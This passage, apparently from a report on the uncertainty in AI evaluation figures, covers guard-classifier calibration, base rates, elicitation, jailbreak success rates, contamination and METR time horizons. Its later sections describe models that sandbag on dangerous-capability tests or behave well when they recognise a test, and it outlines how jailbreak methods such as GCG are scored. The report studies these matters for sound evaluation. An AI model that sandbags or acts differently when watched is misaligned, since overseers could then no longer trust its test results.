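Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. The models were mostly overconfident, and many gave most of their answers with over 90% confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The lowest average ECE of any model was 14.4% for judging users' prompts and 11.4% for judging replies. Calibration also varied widely between datasets. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on one set of prompts and 68.1% on another.

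On jailbreak prompts, the guard model WildGuard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%, even though its F1 score was 92.8%. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. An F1 this high means at most about 13% of the answers were wrong, so overconfidence can explain at most about 13 points of the ECE. If both figures are right, WildGuard was mostly underconfident on these prompts, and lowering all its scores would have made its calibration worse.

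Those models are now old. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared six general-purpose language models and four guard models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. The table shows the general-purpose models, all of which are open and small or medium-sized. The last column uses the models' own confidence ratings, from 1 to 10, instead of probabilities calculated from logits.

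| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE from logits | ECE from 1–10 rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 12.6% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 16.8% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 19.5% | 8.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 19.7% | 16.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 12.7% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 36.8% | 18.9% |

For every model, the ten-point rating was better calibrated than the score with many decimals. Calibration also differed greatly between harmful and harmless content, which the overall expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones, because it confidently flagged nearly everything as harmful. OLMo had one of the lowest ECEs but missed more than half of the harmful items.

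The guard models were better calibrated than the general-purpose models, with an average ECE of about 13% against 20.5% on benchmarks that didn't overlap with the guards' training data. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average of 8.75% for the best-calibrated guard model it tested. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the strongest classifiers in that comparison, gave less reliable confidence scores. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), training Llama Guard models to answer consistently when text was reworded cut their ECE by 35% to 40% on one benchmark.

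An easier remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the gap between the logits by a constant chosen to fit labelled data. Hu's best constants ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. Dividing by 2.7 lowers a score of 0.973 to 0.79, and dividing by 9.0 lowers it to 0.60. The method cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but Hu chose and tested the constants on items from the same benchmarks. When Liu and colleagues chose a constant on one dataset and applied it to others, WildGuard's average ECE on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%.

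Even models built to check other classifiers can be poorly calibrated on new kinds of input. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained models to estimate the probability that a guard model's decision was correct. On datasets left out of training, the best combination still had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 20.6%.

Classifiers can also disagree about the same text. Gemma and Mistral flagged a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools, but OLMo did not. But *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that two newer models usually gave the same label when they applied the rules of the social network Bluesky, and that 95% to 96% of labels stayed the same when the instructions became more or less detailed. The models may have agreed partly because they shared a detailed policy.

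### Why most flags can be wrong

A risk classifier, like a grader, can produce mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose it catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and 1 request in 10,000 is harmful. In a million requests, it catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 10,094 flags, or 0.94%, are correct.

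The share of flags that are correct is called precision. If *π* is the base rate, meaning the share of all requests that are harmful, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}\times\pi}{\text{TPR}\times\pi+\text{FPR}\times(1-\pi)}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, as for graders. The same classifier has very different precision at different base rates.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Share of flags that are correct |
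|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.94% |

In many benchmarks, including Hu's, about half the examples are harmful, which corresponds to the first row. Real traffic can be closer to the last row. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with its main model would break the company's harassment policy. That figure counts the model's outputs rather than users' requests, and OpenAI warns that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision for a plausible range of base rates, since few organisations know their own base rate exactly.

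The base rate also changes what a single score means. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of a classifier trained on posts of which 20% were unsafe and then used where 35% are. If unsafe posts and safe posts each look the same as before, the correct adjustment multiplies the odds of harm by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones, here about 2.2. The adjustment can be much larger. Suppose 0.973 was a correct probability on a test set that was half harmful, which means odds of 36 to 1. On traffic where 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, the odds fall to about 1 to 277, so the same score means a 0.36% chance of harm.

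According to the same guide, as few as 50 labelled examples from the new traffic can restore most of the lost calibration. That could work when 35% of posts are unsafe. But if only 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, a random sample of 50 would almost certainly contain none, so the developer would learn little about how the classifier scores harmful requests.

The classifier is useful even with a precision of 0.94%, because a request it flags is about 94 times as likely to be harmful as a random one. A more careful check can therefore concentrate on the flagged requests. If a second classifier had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 47% of the requests that both flagged would be harmful. In practice the gain would be smaller, because classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, as Kohli found for graders.

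*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage classifier system at Anthropic. The first stage sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of traffic. If 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, at most a fifth of those flags could be correct, even if the system caught every harmful request.

### Choosing a cut-off

To block some messages and allow others, a service needs a cut-off on the score. With calibrated probabilities, the best cut-off depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose letting a harmful message through costs *λ* times as much as blocking a harmless one. If a message has probability *p* of being harmful, blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, and allowing it has an expected cost of *λp*. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

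$$p > \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

The cut-off for acting is 0.5 if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and 0.01 if a miss is 99 times as bad. A score of 0.35 can therefore be high enough to act on, although it looks low to someone who expects a cut-off of 0.5. In the forum post *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a user complained that OpenAI's classifier had flagged an image for violence at a score of about 0.35.

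Hu uses the same costs to choose between classifiers. A classifier's average cost is its false alarm rate times the share of harmless content, plus *λ* times its miss rate times the share of harmful content. If 1 message in 10,000 is harmful, OLMo has a lower average cost than Qwen2.5-32B unless a miss is more than about 1,900 times as bad as a false alarm, even though OLMo misses six times as many harmful items. OLMo might be the better choice for detecting insults, but a ratio of 1,900 could be far too low for detecting help with a biological weapon.

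Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a decision based on such consequences. The company launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries, including a "safety margin" of very probably harmless ones, because misuse could be catastrophic. It later rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, this cut the number of biology queries sent to a less capable model by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught dangerous requests, but the announcement gives no miss rate, so readers can't tell how much of the reduction came from more accurate classification and how much, if any, from accepting more misses.

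Developers often avoid estimating probabilities and the harm from errors by choosing a cut-off that flags a fixed share of ordinary conversations. Cunningham and colleagues set several systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The first three systems they compared refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of Anthropic's own traffic. This difference benefited users, but the share flagged can also rise on other data. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), cut-offs that flagged 1% of WildChat flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of another collection, LMSYS-Chat. Cut-offs that flagged 1% of LMSYS-Chat flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat.

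False positive rates can differ far more on specialist traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's report on an earlier system, gives a rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU and 26.05% on harder ones from GPQA. Both rates have two decimals, but a chemist who saw only the first would badly underestimate how often the classifier would flag harmless questions.

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 gives similarly exact figures, with its monitoring system catching 94.8% of dangerous content in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. The company tested the system on a purpose-built set of difficult examples, including borderline cases from real traffic, conversations found by its investigators and synthetic examples. A different mixture would give a different result. OpenAI reports the figures without the number of examples, a confidence interval or a false positive rate. If the biology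 set had 250 independent examples, the 95% confidence interval would be about 91% to 97%.

An outside test, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, found that the main model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. This doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's 94.8%, because SecureBio measured refusals on its own prompts, while OpenAI measured how often its monitoring system flagged examples OpenAI chose. But a reader who took 94.8% as the chance that GPT-5.6 blocks a dangerous biology request would be far too confident.

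Developers can monitor a service's traffic for changes and adjust the cut-off. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested an automatic alarm on four classifiers. The alarm detected 91.5% of the changes and went off in 5.6% of the comparison runs that had no change. An alarm is only a reason to check, and developers still need fresh labels to set a new cut-off for catching harmful content.

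### When the order of the scores is enough

Many uses of a classifier require only a ranking, not probabilities. If a team can read 500 conversations a day, it can take the 500 with the highest scores, and a score of 0.973 only has to mean "more suspicious than 0.95". The usual measure of ranking quality is AUROC, the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. Temperature scaling changes the scores but not their order, so it cannot improve the team's selection.

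Studies support this defence of uncalibrated scores. The models in *CorrectGuard* were poorly calibrated on new datasets but still ranked decisions well. Hu simulated sending the least confident half of the decisions to human reviewers. The error rate on the rest fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma. Good ranking mattered more than good calibration for this purpose, since OLMo had a lower ECE than Gemma but its error rate on the rest was still 24.7%.

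A classifier that ranks cases well can still produce mostly false alarms when harm is rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. When its cut-off was set to catch about 80% of attacks and attacks made up 2% of cases, the detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At an attack rate of 0.1%, only 0.4% of its alerts would be correct. The detector flagged harmless cases more often when they resembled attacks, so the result also depended on which harmless cases were included.

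The team also can't decide how many reviewers to hire from the order alone. It could read its 500 conversations and still not know whether the next 500 contain 50 harmful ones or none. For that it needs calibrated probabilities or a labelled sample of the conversations it didn't read. It has a similar problem when it merges lists from two classifiers, since a score of 0.9 from one may indicate a lower chance of harm than 0.7 from the other. A single classifier's scores can also change meaning after an update, and OpenAI warns that policies built on its moderation scores may need recalibration.

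Ranking cases by probability can also put less harmful ones ahead of more harmful ones. Google Cloud says its scores measure how likely a text is to belong to a category, not how severe the harm is. "The robot punched me" might score higher for violence than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would consider the second more violent. A team working down the list could spend its day on obvious insults and never reach an ambiguous request for help with a weapon.

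## Errors that a confidence interval leaves out

An ordinary confidence interval accounts for chance in sampling but not for flaws in the test, which stay the same however often the developer repeats it. Suppose a model fails on 4% of real harmful requests. The test prompts are blunter, and it fails on only 2.67% of them on average. The table shows what happens if the developer adds more prompts that are equally blunt.

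| Prompts | Typical number of failures | 95% interval | Chance that the interval contains 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 8 | 1.4% to 5.2% | 81% |
| 3,000 | 80 | 2.1% to 3.3% | 2% |
| 30,000 | 800 | 2.5% to 2.9% | practically zero |

The average squared error of the estimate has two parts:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

Here *p* is the rate the test converges to (2.67%), and the bias is the difference between *p* and the true rate (1.33 points). Only the sampling error shrinks as *n* grows. Going from 300 prompts to 30,000 cuts the typical error from 1.6 points to 1.3 but makes the interval ten times narrower, so the more precise result is more misleading, as with the two imaginary laboratories.

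### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or extra training. If a model fails because it had no calculator or only one attempt, its score understates what a more determined user could get from it.

The best-known case involves CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests that Meta published in 2024. Meta concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. In one group of tests, the model had to find an input that overran a program's memory and made the program print a score it could not normally produce. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 out of 1. Meta had given it the source code and required an answer in a fixed format, with no reasoning.

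Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, reran the tests with Meta's prompt and then with a system called Naptime, which let the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. GPT-4 Turbo's average scores were as follows.

| Set-up | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
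| Reasoning and tools | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This is the source of the often-cited jump from 5% to 100%. Most of the increase came from the reasoning and tools, since extra attempts alone raised the score to only 0.20. The tests also give partial credit, so 0.05 is not quite a 5% success rate. In the reruns with Meta's prompt, every solution earned only half marks.

Gemini 1.5 Pro gained almost as much, reaching 0.99 with tools and 20 attempts, but smaller models gained much less. GPT-3.5 Turbo did about as well with the tools as without them, perhaps because it could not chain the steps together reliably. Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 0.26 under the same conditions as Pro, and up to 0.72 when the researchers added a sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability. Even so, Glazunov and Brand thought models needed substantial progress before they could help much with real security research.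 Meta's conclusion about the danger may have been right in 2024, but its test was poor evidence for it.

Another score jumped because the calculation changed. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, reports that Google DeepMind first gave a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability and later changed it to about 0.72. The test was RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems that take a skilled person several hours. A score of 0 means no improvement on a poor starting solution, and 1 means matching a good human one. In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025, updated 9 May), Google gives the score as 0.73 and says it recalculated the result using METR's method. That method sets a fixed total time, which can be divided into many short runs, and counts the best run on most tasks.

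Both numbers can be correct, because the first describes a single attempt and the second the best of many. But although the score rose almost fivefold, the updated card still says that the model achieves "roughly 10-30% of human expert performance" on average, and still cites the model's "poor median performance" as a reason to think that it could not greatly speed up AI research.

Differences in elicitation can affect scores more than differences between models. Stein-Perlman notes that Anthropic measured Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24 on part of RE-Bench, while METR had measured Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of software repairs with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. For this reason, *Frontier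 Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about ability that doesn't specify the elicitation applies only to one test configuration.

Developers differ in how many attempts they give a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists some cyber tests scored on the best of 30 attempts, others scored on the best of 12, and self-improvement tests often scored on one. If a model solves a task one time in 20, its chance of passing is 5% with one attempt, 46% with 12 and 79% with 30.

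Testers also limit how long an agent can work, often by capping the number of tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular raised their limits. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the cap rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Many earlier models had levelled off quickly, so a cap that made little difference to their results now makes newer models look less capable than they are. The cap also lowers estimates of time horizons, which are separately affected by errors in the human task times used to calculate them. AISI's result covers only cyber tasks, and METR's work suggests that the gains may not continue in all software engineering.

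### What an attack success rate counts

The number of attempts also matters when testers measure safeguards. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that, despite the name, published attack success rates usually give the share of harmful goals achieved rather than the share of attacks that work. They also note that studies differ in how many attempts they allow for each goal.

Their main example is a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods on Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) adds a string of characters to the harmful request and adjusts that string over 500 steps. The researchers then generated one reply for each request, and GCG scored 0.31. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies sampling settings such as temperature. For each request, they generated 8 replies at each of 49 settings, used a scoring model to pick the most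 promising of the 392, and counted a success if the grader judged that reply harmful. This method scored 0.89, and the researchers concluded that it was more effective.

The two scores estimate different quantities. If a request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful reply each time, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 attempts is

$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$$

A high score on the best of 392 attempts therefore doesn't show that the method weakens the model's safeguards at all. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that also gives GCG 392 attempts, using the strings from different steps of its search.

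They then collected 49 replies to each of 100 requests at every setting, using two Llama 2 models. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. This can happen because raising the temperature spreads the risk over more requests. If 20 of the 100 requests always succeed and the others never do, the rate is 20% whether each request gets one attempt or 49. If every request succeeds 20% of the time, the single-attempt rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is almost 100%.

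Repeating a plain request can rival sophisticated attacks. In a comparison of 17 jailbreaks, the best scored 0.88 on Llama 2 7B and most scored below 0.6. Chouldechova and colleagues scored 0.83 by sending the plain requests from that comparison 50 times each at a high temperature. They used a different grader, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a new jailbreak should at least beat repetition before anyone calls it effective.

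The "97.3% safe" model has the same problem, because its score comes from one attempt per prompt. Suppose each prompt were tried ten times and counted as a failure if any attempt failed. The score would fall to about 94.7% if the 8 original failures came from 16 prompts that each fail half the time, but to 76% if every prompt had the same 2.67% chance of failing. To compare such figures across studies, readers need to know the kind of requests, the attacker's resources, the definition of success and the rule for combining attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the rate ambiguously and omit the calculation from their published code.

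### Leaked, faulty and unrealistic test items

Contamination happens when test questions, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. The model can then recall answers it couldn't have worked out. If it has memorised a share *c* of the items and its accuracy on the rest is *a*, its expected score is *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*. With a fifth of the items memorised and 60% accuracy on the rest, the score is 68%. In a safety test, contamination can make a model look safer than it is, because a model trained to refuse a published list of attacks may still comply with others.

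Bean and colleagues give GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, as a likely case of contamination. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions. Slightly harder questions could also cause this drop, so the two sets have to match closely. Contamination can also build up without any leak, because researchers keep the methods that raise scores on a popular benchmark. About four in ten of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed reused existing data, which increases the risk that models were trained on it.

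Wrong answer keys can raise or lower scores. If a tenth of the keys are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%, and a real gap between two good models looks smaller. Error rates can be much higher, as in the set of database questions mentioned earlier, where an estimated 39% of tasks contained mistakes. Faulty items can also give credit for the wrong skill. In another group of Meta's cyber tests, Glazunov and Brand found that some programs crashed on any unexpected character, so a model could pass without finding the intended flaw. When they removed this shortcut, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

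In safety tests, a harmless prompt labelled as harmful is the equivalent of a wrong answer key. The comparison of 17 jailbreaks used 160 prompts, each meant to break a rule in AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might break it in seven and would not break it in two. A success rate of over 0.80 in this category was therefore weak evidence of whether GPT-4 was unsafe. If 60 of the developer's 300 prompts were harmless and none of these caused a failure, the failure rate on the harmful ones would be 8 in 240, or 3.3%. If all 8 failures were answers to harmless prompts, that rate would be zero.

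Test items may not resemble real use, even if they are sound and the model has not seen them before. Bean and colleagues looked for this problem in 445 articles on benchmarks, published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They selected these from 46,114 articles using keywords, a language model and then a review by 29 experts, who answered a fixed list of questions about each of the 445. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only constructed ones. About half of the articles (53.4%) gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

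These percentages have their own measurement error. When two experts reviewed the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The decimals are therefore doubtful, and so is the exact figure of 16% for articles that used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, although it would still be low after any plausible correction. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to these conferences.

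Safety benchmarks cover only part of the range of real misuse. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 (81%) tested only known risks with predetermined triggers, and just two tested for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Only 72 included a statement of which risks they left out. When Yu and colleagues adjusted failure rates for how common each kind of request is in real conversations, models with similar scores could differ about tenfold in implied risk. This difference is calculated rather than observed in actual harms, but a confidence interval around the benchmark score would not reflect it.

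### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways this could happen. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous skill such as hacking, which is called sandbagging. Or it might behave well while it believes people are watching.

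If the developer's model recognises half of the 300 prompts as test prompts and never fails on those, but fails 5.3% of the time on the rest, the measured rate will be 2.67%. Adding more prompts of the same kind would not change this. Better graders would not change it either, because the model's replies to the prompts it recognises are harmless.

This bias is hard to measure, because testers would need to know how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test. They can more easily measure some of the skills involved. Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on 11 challenges to see whether it could reason about its own situation, for example by changing the settings that restricted it. The model had no successes in 50 trials on 8 of them. Google took such results as evidence that the model could not seriously undermine human control. The results don't show how often the model recognised a test, and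 they are too old to reassure anyone about current models.

Training a model to perform a dangerous skill might reveal ability it was holding back. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work where people can supply examples, such as known software vulnerabilities. It would not work for skills that no human has, because nobody could write the training examples.

### Why a low score is not an upper limit

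Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might succeed with better tools, more training or different prompts. Testers have no principled way to know when they have found everything a model can do. A model might also have most of the skills for a dangerous task and learn the missing one from material in its instructions.

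A success proves a lower bound on a model's ability only if the model passed for the right reason, and GPT-4 Turbo's 0.76 included passes through a shortcut. One success in 20 attempts is enough for an attacker who can check each result automatically, but not for one who has a single chance. Barnett and Thiergart themselves warn that ability shown in one setting may not carry over to another.

Developers do draw conclusions from a model's failures. Google states in its card that poor results on its older hacking challenges rule out the ability to automate attacks fully, because a model would need the skills they test. This reasoning is sound if those skills are necessary and the test brought out whatever skill the model has. Google made a similar argument about AI research based on the model's typical run, although its best runs sometimes matched or beat the human solution. Those best runs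 matter more to someone who can run the model many times and keep the best result.

Barnett and Thiergart thought future models might need less help from special tools. The newer evidence is mixed. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote supporting software for weaker ones. This software raised GPT-5.4-mini's score in every run, by 0.275 on average, but stronger recipients gained less because they had fewer errors left to correct. AISI, however, found that newer models gained more from larger token budgets.

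AISI's approach can still make a low score more informative. If the success rate stops rising over several doublings of the token budget, more tokens alone probably won't change the result. If it is still rising at the cap, the test stopped too early. But a flat curve applies only to the tools and methods tried. Glazunov and Brand expected scores with Meta's original prompt to level off at around 0.50, on tests where the same model scored 1.00 with better tools.

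For misuse, testers only need to find more of a model's abilities than attackers can. They can then state a conditional upper bound, such as "nobody using known tools and less than $10,000 would succeed more than 5% of the time". Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle but doubt that current tests achieve it, particularly against states or after a model's weights leak. AISI's long runs cost about $10 each on average, so a determined attacker could easily spend more than many testers have. Even the conditional bound fails for a misaligned AI acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no human had managed to bring out.

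### Estimating the size of a systematic error

A developer can report systematic error by recalculating the result under the best and worst plausible assumptions. Suppose the developer thinks its grader catches between 60% and 100% of harmful replies, and that the model recognises between 0% and 30% of the prompts as tests. If the grader never flags a harmless reply and the model never gives a harmful reply to a prompt it recognises, the true rate of harmful replies is the observed rate divided by the share of harmful replies caught, then divided by the share of prompts not recognised.

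| | Grader catches all failures | Grader catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Model recognises no prompts | 2.7% | 4.4% |
| Model recognises 30% of prompts | 3.8% | 6.3% |

Applying the same corrections to the ends of the Wilson interval gives a range of 1.4% to about 12%. This is not a 95% interval, because nobody knows how likely each assumption is. But readers can see that doubt about the grader widens the range more than doubt about test recognition does. Even with unlimited prompts, these two doubts would leave a range of 2.7% to 6.3% if the observed rate stayed the same.

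A developer can test some of these assumptions by writing new prompts and comparing the results with the old ones, raising the token cap, or asking specialists to look for faulty items. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items secret so that later tests can reveal contamination. Google's staff, with help from AI, read the best, median and worst runs on RE-Bench to look for errors and cheating, and found nothing they thought would invalidate the results. They described these as basic checks, and reading a few runs could easily miss a rare fault.

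Some errors remain that nobody can measure in time, and for these the developer has to rely on expert judgement. Suppose specialists think that the test understates the failure rate by somewhere between 0 and 3 points, with every value equally likely. The average correction is 1.5 points, and its standard deviation is 3/√12, or 0.87. The corrected estimate is then 4.2%, and its standard error is

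$$\sqrt{0.93^2 + 0.87^2} \approx 1.27 \text{ points}$$

Using a hundred times as many prompts would reduce this only to 0.87. The developer could report "about 4%, give or take 2.5 points" and state how much of the uncertainty comes from judgement.

The experts' range may itself be too narrow, especially if they designed the test. Asking people who had no part in the test, and showing them past errors first, would help. Someone who knows that one model's score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on the same tests is less likely to assume that weak elicitation lowers scores by only a few points.

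## The uncertainty in METR's time-horizon estimates

METR's time horizons are among the best-known measurements of AI ability, and they are subject to most of the errors described so far. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks the model completes with a 50% success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. The horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

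A horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. A model that succeeds at a two-hour task usually finishes it several times faster than a person would.

### From task results to a horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, grouped into 79 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. A program scores each answer as a pass or a fail, so grading errors matter less than in safety tests.

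METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks against the clock, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that hosts the chart. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one very slow attempt has less influence than it would in an ordinary average. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR has no usable human time for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead.

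Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a note by Alexander Barry, gives the formula:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time a task takes a human, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The software finds the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Each task has a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size, which stops large families from dominating.

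The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate *p*:

$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) acknowledges that two parameters can't fit the top and bottom of the curve separately, so a model that improves on the hardest tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

METR calculates the 95% interval with a bootstrap. It draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and then does the same for tasks within families and attempts within tasks. It refits the curve to each new dataset, and the spread of the resulting horizons gives the interval. Resampling whole families accounts for similarities among their tasks, but the procedure treats each task's human completion time as exact.

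### When a model solves nearly every task

The method works best when a model passes many tasks and fails many others on either side of its horizon. Suppose a model solves 90% of one-hour tasks, and the suite also has 20 eight-hour tasks. A curve through the success rates at those two lengths gives these horizons:

| Eight-hour tasks solved | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 8 hours |
| 12 of 20 | 13 hours |
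| 14 of 20 | 30 hours |
| 16 of 20 | 280 hours |

Solving 14 tasks instead of 12 more than doubles the horizon, and solving 16 instead of 14 multiplies it by more than nine. At 18, the success rate would be 90% at both lengths, so the curve would be flat and never reach 50%. Some of the random datasets in a bootstrap leave out most of the tasks the model failed, so the upper end of the interval can become extremely large.

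Failures on easy tasks can raise a model's 50% horizon. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there flatten it, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Barry recalculated the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

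### The Claude Opus 4.6 estimate

METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026, with a horizon of about 14.5 hours and a 95% interval of 6 to 98 hours. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its calculations, and the estimate fell to 11 hours 59 minutes. Ajeya Cotra of METR gives the new interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

The mistake was in how the software fitted the curve. It subtracted a penalty proportional to *β*² from the score it used to choose *h* and *β*, so the values it chose were not the most likely ones. Statisticians use such penalties, known as regularization, to stop a curve from following noise too closely. This one made every curve slightly too flat by shrinking its slope, *β*. The strongest models' curves therefore reached 50% too late, which raised their horizons, while weak models' horizons were generally too low.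 The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

The 2.5-hour correction is small compared with the interval, whose upper end is 12 times its lower end. That range covers 3.6 doublings, or about two years of progress at the original pace of one doubling every seven months. With an interval this wide, the 59 minutes in the estimate are as uninformative as the last digit of "97.3% safe".

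Barry also tried other reasonable ways to analyse the data. The table shows roughly how each would change the corrected estimate for Opus 4.6. Where he gives no separate figure for Opus 4.6, the table uses his typical percentages for recent models.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Use a different curve | down to about 8 hours |
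| Correct for random error in the human times | about 8 hours, but anywhere from 5 to 12 |
| Leave out the tasks that METR has published | 7.2 hours |

The published tasks matter so much because Opus 4.6 did very well on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems that contributes only five tasks to the suite. Its high scores could have been a sign of contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the published tasks. Barry thinks the scores are real and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon.

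Almost all of these results lie inside the interval, and Barry thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of analysis. But all the changes lower the estimate, while the interval extends much further above 12 hours than below it. The very high values in the interval result from a shortage of long tasks and are not evidence that the model's horizon might be 60 hours.

### How news and forecasts used the figure

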